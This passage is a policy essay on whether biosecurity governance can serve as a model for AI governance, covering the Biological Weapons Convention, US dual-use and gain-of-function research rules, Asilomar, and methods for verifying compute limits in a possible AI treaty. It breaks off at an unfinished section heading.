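# What biosecurity governance offers AI governance: the Biological Weapons Convention, dual-use research and Asilomar

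## The biological precedents, and the argument that AI needs its own rules

Biosecurity governance consists of the treaties, laws, funding conditions and professional customs through which governments and scientists try to prevent harm from biological weapons, laboratory accidents and the misuse of published research. Much of it goes back to the 1970s. In recent years, people who design rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have studied it for arrangements they could copy. Biology interests them because, like AI, it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can do good or serious harm. Other researchers, including some biosecurity specialists, want a separate AI regime, with rules and institutions neither borrowed from nor shared with another field.

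### Three precedents

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it as the foundational treaty of global biosecurity and its resources as meagre. The treaty has no verification system, meaning agreed procedures such as inspections and data checks that let members establish whether others comply. Instead, it relies on confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and defence programmes. Members have promised to exchange these reports, but nobody checks them for accuracy. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a member.

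Research oversight deals with legitimate science. Its central category is dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, wide harm. DURC overlaps with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits and is disputed when it could make a pathogen more dangerous. Laboratories also follow four biosafety levels, which are sets of precautions that get stricter as the work gets more dangerous. In the United States, the review rules apply mainly to federally funded research, according to *Anticipating Biological Risk* from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. These rules are changing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts that a presidential order of May 2025 required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until a new framework was ready,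 and that a 2026 policy now prohibits federal support for defined kinds of it.

The Asilomar conference of 1975 concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists feared that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer in people, and in 1974 a committee of them called for a moratorium on certain experiments. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials then met in California to decide whether to lift it. According to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), they agreed that the research should continue under restrictions, and US guidelines soon reflected their recommendations.

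### AI in biology, and biology as a model for AI

Writers on this subject often treat two questions as one. One is how to govern AI used in biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), for example, asks Congress to extend dual-use research oversight to computer-only work and to private companies, and the think tank CEPA considers how states might supplement the BWC to cover weapons developed with AI. In both cases AI is a new tool for biological work, so biology's rules apply to it.

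The other question is whether biology's rules are a template for governing AI in general. In *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) propose the US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, as a precedent for licensing AI developers while a model is still in training. The licence would cover even models with no knowledge of biology. They base their case on features they think the two fields share to some extent: governments lack expertise, the risks are hard to forecast, and some harm may arise before a product is released. They also draw a warning from the programme about checklist-based rules that neglect risk.

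*Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses AI tools for designing proteins, then recommends the BWC's small support unit and the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as templates for bringing expertise into AI safety institutes. The danger posed by protein-design tools may be a good reason to regulate them, but it is not evidence that a biological institution would work for AI in general. The two claims are easy to confuse, and what follows is about the second.

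### Four technologies compared

Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them partly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance. He rates each on four characteristics:

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to enter | Physical assets that can be controlled |
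|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | At first, less so later | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

He then matches kinds of AI to kinds of governance. An international structure like the nuclear one might suit AI that threatens broad harm, is expensive to build and depends on compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models) that governments can monitor. His model for AI with minimal risks is the Internet, where governments paid for early research and then left standards to private bodies. He suggests the genetic-engineering model for AI that is very dangerous but that many people can build. He would rely there on trusted go-betweens such as the US National Academies, which helped biologists turn norms they already held into guidelines, and perhaps on an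 international body modeled on the World Health Organization.

Vermeer's comparison gives only limited support to biology as a model for AI, for two reasons. First, he sets biological weapons aside and treats recombinant DNA as it stood at the time of Asilomar, which is why "dual use" gets a "no" in his table. His finding therefore bears on Asilomar and later moratoria, and hardly at all on the BWC or on DURC. Second, accessible, dangerous AI that runs on ordinary hardware has the same profile as encryption in his table, including the lack of physical assets, whereas genetic engineers work with cell cultures and human subjects, which the law can regulate. Vermeer turns to genetic engineering largely because US attempts to restrict encryption went badly. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, American firms lost sales, and weak "export-grade" standards left security holes that outlived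 the policy. That is a sensible reason to prefer the genetic engineering model, but it rests on the model's better results and has little to do with any likeness to AI.

He also acknowledges that the recombinant DNA researchers were a fairly small community who broadly agreed that the risks were real. He finds no such agreement about AI, and expects an AI moratorium to fail without it. His scenarios also sort AI by the cost of entry, which can change overnight. A frontier model that took enormous compute to train belongs with nuclear technology until its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), after which it belongs with the cheap and accessible kind.

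### The case against the biological analogy

David Manheim, who works on both pandemic and AI risk, makes the most direct attack on the analogy in a short post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024). Manheim compares the two risks under three headings and concludes that the differences are much more compelling than the similarities.

Manheim first argues that pathogens and AI differ in what they can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are the subject of a vast research effort. AI could do harm through bodies too, but also through computer systems, infrastructure, markets, courts and politics, few of which were built to withstand attack. Readers objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that no immunologist would call immunology well understood. Manheim answered that the same logic applies to other hosts, and that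 medicine has accepted, if expensive, ways to find out whether something works, whereas nobody can establish that an AI system is safe without deploying it. The comparison still holds in late 2026 because it depends on the nature of the technologies, which legislation cannot change.

For mitigation, biology has health systems that governments can turn against a pandemic, decades of work on laboratory accidents, and a weapons ban whose violations everyone recognises as such. For AI, Manheim counted at most a few thousand people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, with no international law against dangerous systems. The head count is out of date, but no treaty bans dangerous AI in the way the BWC bans biological weapons. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, lag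 behind what the models can do. Manheim is somewhat generous to biology when he describes violations of the weapons ban in recent decades as few, small and unsuccessful, which is true only if one starts counting after the Soviet programme.

Manheim's last heading is standards, and this part of his argument is out of date. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew what AI developers should report, that no body existed to receive reports, and that nothing obliged anyone to follow safety standards. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed the following month, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also requires the large ones to publish and follow a safety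 framework, though each company writes its own. China has added an article on AI safety to its Cybersecurity Law, and a national governance framework there sorts AI risks into five tiers, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Manheim's contrast still holds for motive, because biologists protect their own health by following safety protocols, while AI researchers who skip a precaution run no comparable personal risk. They therefore have less self-interest in following a rule copied from the laboratory.

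Much of what Manheim lists under mitigation and standards describes how far governance had developed by 2024. If biology has reporting channels and AI has none, that could equally be a reason to copy them. Manheim partly grants this, writing that the differences are a reason for caution about analogies but not in themselves a reason to reject parallel approaches, and that comparison can still be useful for analysis.

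Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Manheim's post that it makes no sense to ask whether the similarities outweigh the differences without saying what the analogy is for. His example was that he and Manheim are nearly identical in cardiovascular physiology but probably quite different in their taste in films, and that there is no overall score. He then imagined two conversations in which someone cites Manheim's post to dismiss a comparison that Byrnes thinks is sound. In the first, the other person argues that the world may neglect AI safety even after a frightening incident, since it kept neglecting pandemics after COVID-19. In the second, someone who wants superintelligent AI released to everyone is asked whether publishing a recipe for a new pandemic would be praiseworthy.

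Manheim replied that careful reasoners can separate the similarities from the differences, but that in his experience people mostly do not. He was willing to say that AI resembles biological weapons in that countries will pursue it because it looks powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes control. But he strongly opposed the general claim that AI needs regulating "the way biological pathogens are". He also offered to soften his title by adding the word "often". By then he and Byrnes were close on method and differed mainly over how much care to expect of other people. Byrnes has the better argument about method, and it requires anyone who borrows a rule from biology to name the particular feature the rule depends on and show that AI has it.

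### The case for a separate regime

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, make the boldest demand for new institutions. In *The AI power paradox* (2023) they call for "starting from scratch". They argue that AI moves too fast for ordinary rule-making, since the compute behind the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. It is easy to copy, and Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the Internet within days of its release. It is general, so a system built to diagnose diseases might also help to create one. Private companies control it, and governments do not fully understand it. Each of these features would strain older forms of governance, and they think the combination makes those forms hopeless.

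The proposals that follow are less new than the slogan implies. Bremmer and Suleyman model their regime on the bodies that oversee global financial stability, and in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) they compare a single rogue model to a virus to explain its danger. They also want AI companies to be parties to international agreements, a proposal in which Suleyman had an obvious interest.

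Other critics object to nuclear precedents in particular. AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with no input as scarce as enriched uranium, and that its strategic value grows gradually, whereas a first nuclear bomb transforms a state's strategic position at once. It calls for standards specific to AI but expects existing institutions to handle much of the governance, following the model of civil aviation and telecommunications. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes the related argument that society should use the "adaptation buffer", the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare its defences.

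Nearly all of these arguments are directed at the nuclear comparison, and they lose some force against the biological one. Microbes multiply, genetic sequences can be sent as computer files, and the skills used to make vaccines could also make a weapon, so biosecurity specialists have long had to govern things that copy easily and have many uses. The points about private control and speed hold up better. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) lists among the lessons of US oversight that DURC policy missed significant work outside government-supported institutions, and frontier AI companies fund most of their own research. As for speed, the BWC's members fully review the treaty only about once every five years.

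### What a precedent can do without close likeness

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She finds that they use the analogy in several ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike, although the standard complaint against such works is that the technologies differ too much.

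Historical precedents can supply concepts for AI governance. Strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals refrain from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's systems. Precedents can also supply warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in US superiority, and rivals could reject an AI treaty that froze one country's lead for the same reason. Precedents also widen the range of options. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international authority, which makes it harder to dismiss an equally drastic proposal for AI as absurd.

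Analogies to biology can be used in all these ways too, though Hatz studied only the nuclear literature. She describes how authors use an analogy but does not test whether using it improves policy. She also excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case, so her sample leans towards authors who already thought the comparison worth making.

The kind of evidence available differs from one biological precedent to the next. The BWC's history records what states agreed to, what they refused and what some were later caught doing, but where nobody inspects, there is little evidence about states that were never caught. Oversight programmes leave a record of their rules, their revisions and the work they covered or missed, but no trace of the accidents that reviews prevented. Accounts of Asilomar come from participants, many of whose reputations are tied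 to the story, and from historians who have checked it against the archives.

All of this evidence comes from a small number of cases. Hatz collects the usual cautions from the nuclear literature: history cannot be rerun for comparison, a single case proves little, and the surviving record may be biased. Three biological cases are not much better, because they differ both in who made the rules and in what the rules were for, and nobody can tell which difference produced which result. They are also the famous cases, so they may not be representative. Such evidence can refute general claims more easily than it can establish them. The Soviet programme is enough to show that a weapons ban does not guarantee compliance, but one moratorium that scientists respected is weak evidence of how often they would respect another.

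## Evidence from a treaty's history: the Biological Weapons Convention

### A ban defined by purpose

The BWC has 15 articles and, in 2024, had 187 member states. It has no list of forbidden organisms or equipment. Members may hold any germ or toxin for peaceful or protective purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes, and holding it for any other reason is a violation. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet, as Richard Guthrie points out in *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The drawback is that an inspector cannot recognise a violation by sight, because the same vat of bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends.

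A member that suspects another of cheating can call a formal meeting of the members or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine. Delegations from 89 countries attended the meeting that September, where US and Ukrainian experts presented a long rebuttal, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), which gives the American side. The members reached no common finding, and the Security Council later declined to investigate. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. The United States and China both have that veto, so an AI treaty with the same complaints procedure would be weakest against the two leading AI powers.

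Apart from such complaints, members rely on the confidence-building measures, which are annual reports that began in 1987. Each state is supposed to send its report by 15 April. In 2024 the unit that handles the reports had three full-time staff.

### Why the treaty had no inspections

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, which already saw little military use for them. They act slowly and unpredictably, and they can infect the side that releases them. Britain, which had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, held that verification was not technically possible. James Lewis wrote for CEPA in August 2026 that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early attempts at control, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

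A government that expected little from biological weapons could therefore tolerate the risk of a ban that nobody could check, because it did not expect to lose much if a rival secretly kept them.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty while serving as one of the three governments that formally administered it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Soviet programme, Biopreparat, which ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled enormous quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

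Other governments had one strong hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk and the United States suspected a leak from a military site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The scale of the programme became known only after two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992.

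Wasil and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of verification and on self-reporting. They are clearly right about self-reporting, since the yearly reports began while Biopreparat was operating and did not expose it. It is less certain that inspections would have done better. Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that some BWC experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme.

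After the Cold War, the members tried to add the verification measures that the treaty lacked. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint, and a separate negotiating body then spent years drafting a legally binding protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks collapsed. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also feared that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information. Both objections are hard to satisfy at once, because inspectors with the power to search undeclared sites would also see more trade secrets.

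### Negotiations since 2022

The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures". *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists Russia's accusations about Ukraine among the events that prompted this. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a result.

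In September 2025 the United States appeared to change its position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel doubted that AI alone could fill the gap in verification but saw a political opening, since US officials had for decades given tepid answers to calls for binding verification. By early December he was warning that the lack of follow-up could waste this opening.

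Little came of the promise. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an observer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the group's session that December. Instead, it held one lunchtime event, on the 15th. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification measures only in his last paragraph, and did not connect them with AI there. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* suggests that AI could analyse verification data faster than people can. But that would require members to hand over the data, which they have not agreed to do.

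UN staff calculated that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of the working group's draft report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives two reasons to treat that figure with caution: the agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the members do not adopt the whole report, and the unsettled passages include some of the oldest disputes. On verification, the draft's main result would be another working group, which the treaty's 2027 review conference would set up. Delegates disagree even about that group's agenda. The United States proposed limiting it to the core ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty. In August the US delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally binding". Iran and Russia have objected to other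 parts of the report.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and runs until 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether to move the work to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

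### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Wasil and colleagues use the BWC as one of five case studies in how states control dual-use technologies:

| Agreement | Means of checking | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections of nuclear sites | Iran's secret nuclear programme, which an opposition group revealed in 2002 |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 |
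| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods |
| BWC | Yearly reports that nobody checks | The Soviet programme, which defectors exposed |

They conclude that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any international AI agreement, but their cases support a more modest claim, that inspection rights are valuable mainly because they let other states act on a tip-off. States broke or obstructed all five agreements, including the three with inspections. Iranian exiles exposed Iran's programme, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed the violations, which led to sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal. After Sverdlovsk, nobody could go into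 the Soviet Union to confirm a violation. On this evidence, an AI agreement would also need whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to supply the tips.

Verification does not have to be complete when a treaty is signed. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first arms control agreements with satellites and intelligence because the Soviets objected to inspectors on their soil. But the BWC shows the risk of relying on adding verification later. Its members have been trying to add it since 1991, and any state that prefers the treaty as it is can block them.

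Many commentators feared that biological weapons would become widespread over the past half-century. Guthrie counts it as an underlying success that they did not, and he credits the BWC with a major part in that. The treaty also gave governments a clear standard by which to condemn such weapons. But Lewis calls the weapons easy to make and hard to use, and a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) writes in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that it is not obvious they would be useful to a state. Most governments might therefore have done without them even if there had been no treaty. With only one such treaty, and no comparable half-century without it, nobody can say how much of the restraint it caused.

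This history is hard to apply to AI mainly because the states that gave up biological weapons did not much want them. By contrast, American politicians and AI executives are calling for the United States to keep its lead in AI and lock China out. States would gain more by cheating on an AI treaty, so verification would be more necessary, but they would also be less willing to sign one.

Lewis thinks they will not sign without a shared sense of threat. He argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders one, and that a generation of agreements followed. In August 2026 he saw nothing similar for AI. China and Russia seemed to him unwilling to discuss its risks seriously, and he thought China might enter negotiations only to slow the United States down. He recalls that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its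 own.

Part of this is now out of date. In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up what CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* calls a safety channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was due to meet by November. This is some evidence that the two sides are willing to talk, but a dialogue commits neither to any limit, and Lewis's doubts were about formal agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect a severe scare to move rivals to cooperate. They add that even frightened states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot check on each other, so it makes sense to develop ways to check before the scare comes.

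### What an AI inspector could look for

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model, and suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The run then needs:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work by a single chip;
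- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds;
- (2.5 × 10^11) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts. A small biological laboratory, by contrast, uses ordinary equipment and an unremarkable amount of power, and its operators can claim to be making vaccines.

Both American objections of 2001 are therefore easier to answer for AI, at least for large training runs. Mahley objected that cheats would work at undeclared sites. Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, think that under an agreement inspectors would very likely know about large clusters of chips, though they might not know about small secret ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips rather than data centres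 in general, because most data centres contain no AI chips and some run governments' classified networks.

The objection about proprietary information is easier to meet if inspectors can learn what they need from outside the machines. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training in a site's overall electricity use. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation, and their method looks for that cycle in the power readings. On simulated data it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. They then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only wildly varying the amount of work in each cycle succeeded. In its strongest form this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale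 tests the disguise also roughly doubled or tripled the compute needed to reach the same result, and sometimes raised it further.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a chip drew while idle, training a model or running one. A detector that had learned only the permitted activities flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. A serious weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The detector would then learn to accept training and might raise no alarm later. The BWC's yearly reports similarly depend on honest declarations, but here inspectors could at least supervise the recording.

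These results are promising, but they come from a simulation and small-scale hardware tests, and inspectors at a real site would meet other kinds of computing work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could get round the hardware methods until researchers improve them substantially. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, but the Soviet case is a reason not to expect too much of them, since Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and sixteen years still passed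 before Pasechnik defected.

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would leave gaps. Once a model exists, someone can copy its weights onto ordinary storage and run it on far fewer chips than training took, so copies are much harder to detect than the training run. A state could also spread training over many smaller sites, and Baker and colleagues list large, decentralised collections of chips among the things inspectors would have to rule out. Choi and colleagues describe a subtler evasion, in which a state does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a larger training run at a monitored site. To catch that, inspectors would have to read the training code, which again raises the problem of trade secrets.

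The footprint will also shrink. With chips four times as fast, the training run above needs about 7,200 of them, and if researchers also learn to produce the same model with a tenth of the operations, it needs about 720. The run would then use 10^25 operations, so a treaty limit of 10^26 would not cover it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model stayed under a limit on operations does not prove that the limit was the right one.

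The BWC does not have this problem, because it bans whatever anyone intends as a weapon, and new organisms have never made it obsolete. But a ban based on intent makes violations very hard to verify. A limit on compute would be far easier to verify, but governments would have to keep lowering it as methods improved. If they ran an AI treaty as they run the BWC, with a full review every five years and a veto for every member, the limit would soon be out of date.

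## Evidence from oversight programmes: dual-use and gain-of-function research

Since 2011 the US government has rewritten its conditions for funding risky biological research several times, usually after an alarm. Wolinetz (2024), a former official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, told the Senate that officials spent years on each policy but were still reacting to the obvious threat of the time. AI policymakers can therefore compare several designs that one country tried on the same problem.

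### Bird flu and the first policies

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made bird-flu viruses that could pass between mammals. A federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily halted such work and, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, resumed it only in January 2013. The advisory board came in far too late, after the experiments were over, when its members could only argue about publication.

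The first DURC policy, of March 2012, moved the review earlier by telling federal agencies to search the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 named pathogens and toxins. A second policy, issued in September 2014 and due to take effect a year later, made universities and other research institutions responsible for screening their own work. Chemistry World's *White House tightens oversight of dangerous studies* reported fears that it would hold up critical studies. Neither policy covered equally worrying experiments on pathogens that were not on the list.

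Also in 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird-flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, until it had a better way to review such work. The pause, which lasted until December 2017, was an odd response to the accidents, because they came from poor handling and storage, not gain-of-function experiments. The accidents gave critics of those experiments a chance to press their case, but were evidence about laboratory safety in general.

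### Three reviews in five years

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, ended the pause with a new framework that had no list of pathogens. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, roughly one that researchers had made more dangerous and that was likely to spread easily and cause severe disease. A group inside HHS then weighed the risks and benefits and gave the funding agency a non-binding recommendation.

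Few proposals reached that group. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). HHS had reviewed only three proposals since 2017, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The auditors advised HHS to set a written standard for "reasonably anticipated", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Without one, staff at the funding agency decided for themselves what to refer. For example, NIH staff had judged that experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which NIH partly funded, fell outside the framework, so the HHS reviewers never saw them.

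Three referrals could mean that very little research of this kind existed, or that the agencies referred too little of it. The audit's count does not show which is true, or whether the reviews prevented any accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that such a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in any year. Three projects running for five years would then cause 0.015 accidents on average, so there would most likely be none whether review was strict, lax or absent.

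The benefits are nearly as hard to measure. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) finds that gain-of-function work has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that there is no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to practical benefits. GAO again asked HHS to publish more about how it assesses and reduces risks, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

### A policy that never took effect

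COVID-19 and the dispute over Wuhan led the White House to issue a single policy in May 2024, replacing both the DURC rules and the 2017 framework. It covered many more pathogens and required scientists to screen their own proposals before their institutions and funders did. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was still narrower than an earlier proposal. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worries about obstructing useful research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was "cautiously optimistic". Another scientist they interviewed was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the projects under review.

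Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed the order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. When the deadline passed in early September, Reason (2025) reported that no new policy had appeared and quoted the geneticist Bryce Nickels, a critic of gain-of-function research, who called this "very disappointing". The replacement policy came almost eleven months after the deadline.

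### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House released on 28 July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project counts as dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

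1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
2. weakening the body's immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's effect;
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
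6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The policy applies to almost any harmful microbe or toxin, which its drafters describe as a move from lists to risk. It also defines some of the language that had troubled the auditors. Research has the "potential" for one of these outcomes if relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of it occurring. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The second condition is still very broad because it covers harm to health, agriculture, national security, the environment or the economy, with examples that include hunting and fishing.

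Researchers make the first judgement and attest to it in writing. If a project might qualify, they and a committee of at least five experts at their institution assess its risks and benefits. A single national review body, which the funding agencies set up, then has about 90 days to advise the funder on whether the ban applies to the project. The policy calls this body an independent third party and forbids conflicts of interest, but its members include government officials and it only makes recommendations. The body may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work raises no concern.

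Scientists who realise that their work may have gone beyond what the rules allow must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding at once and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Separate provisions bar funding for research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern abroad.

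Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gronvall thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease, which was very different from her view of the 2024 policy. The American Society for Microbiology objected that a ban could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

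The projects already on hold give these critics some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 are still on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials identified three projects in five years under the 2017 framework, then stopped 40 in one year under the 2025 order. Much of the difference must come from how they defined the danger and how eagerly they looked for it, since the research did not become thirteen times as dangerous in between.

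Much now depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy's introduction sets a deadline of 180 days for this guidance, but its section on implementation sets one of 120 days. The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November 2026, and NIH appears to have missed it. A week later, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes for researchers, included NIH notices issued as late as 16 November but no guidance on this policy. It described the paused work as still waiting for that guidance. This evidence is indirect and covers only NIH.

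### Three choices that AI rules also face

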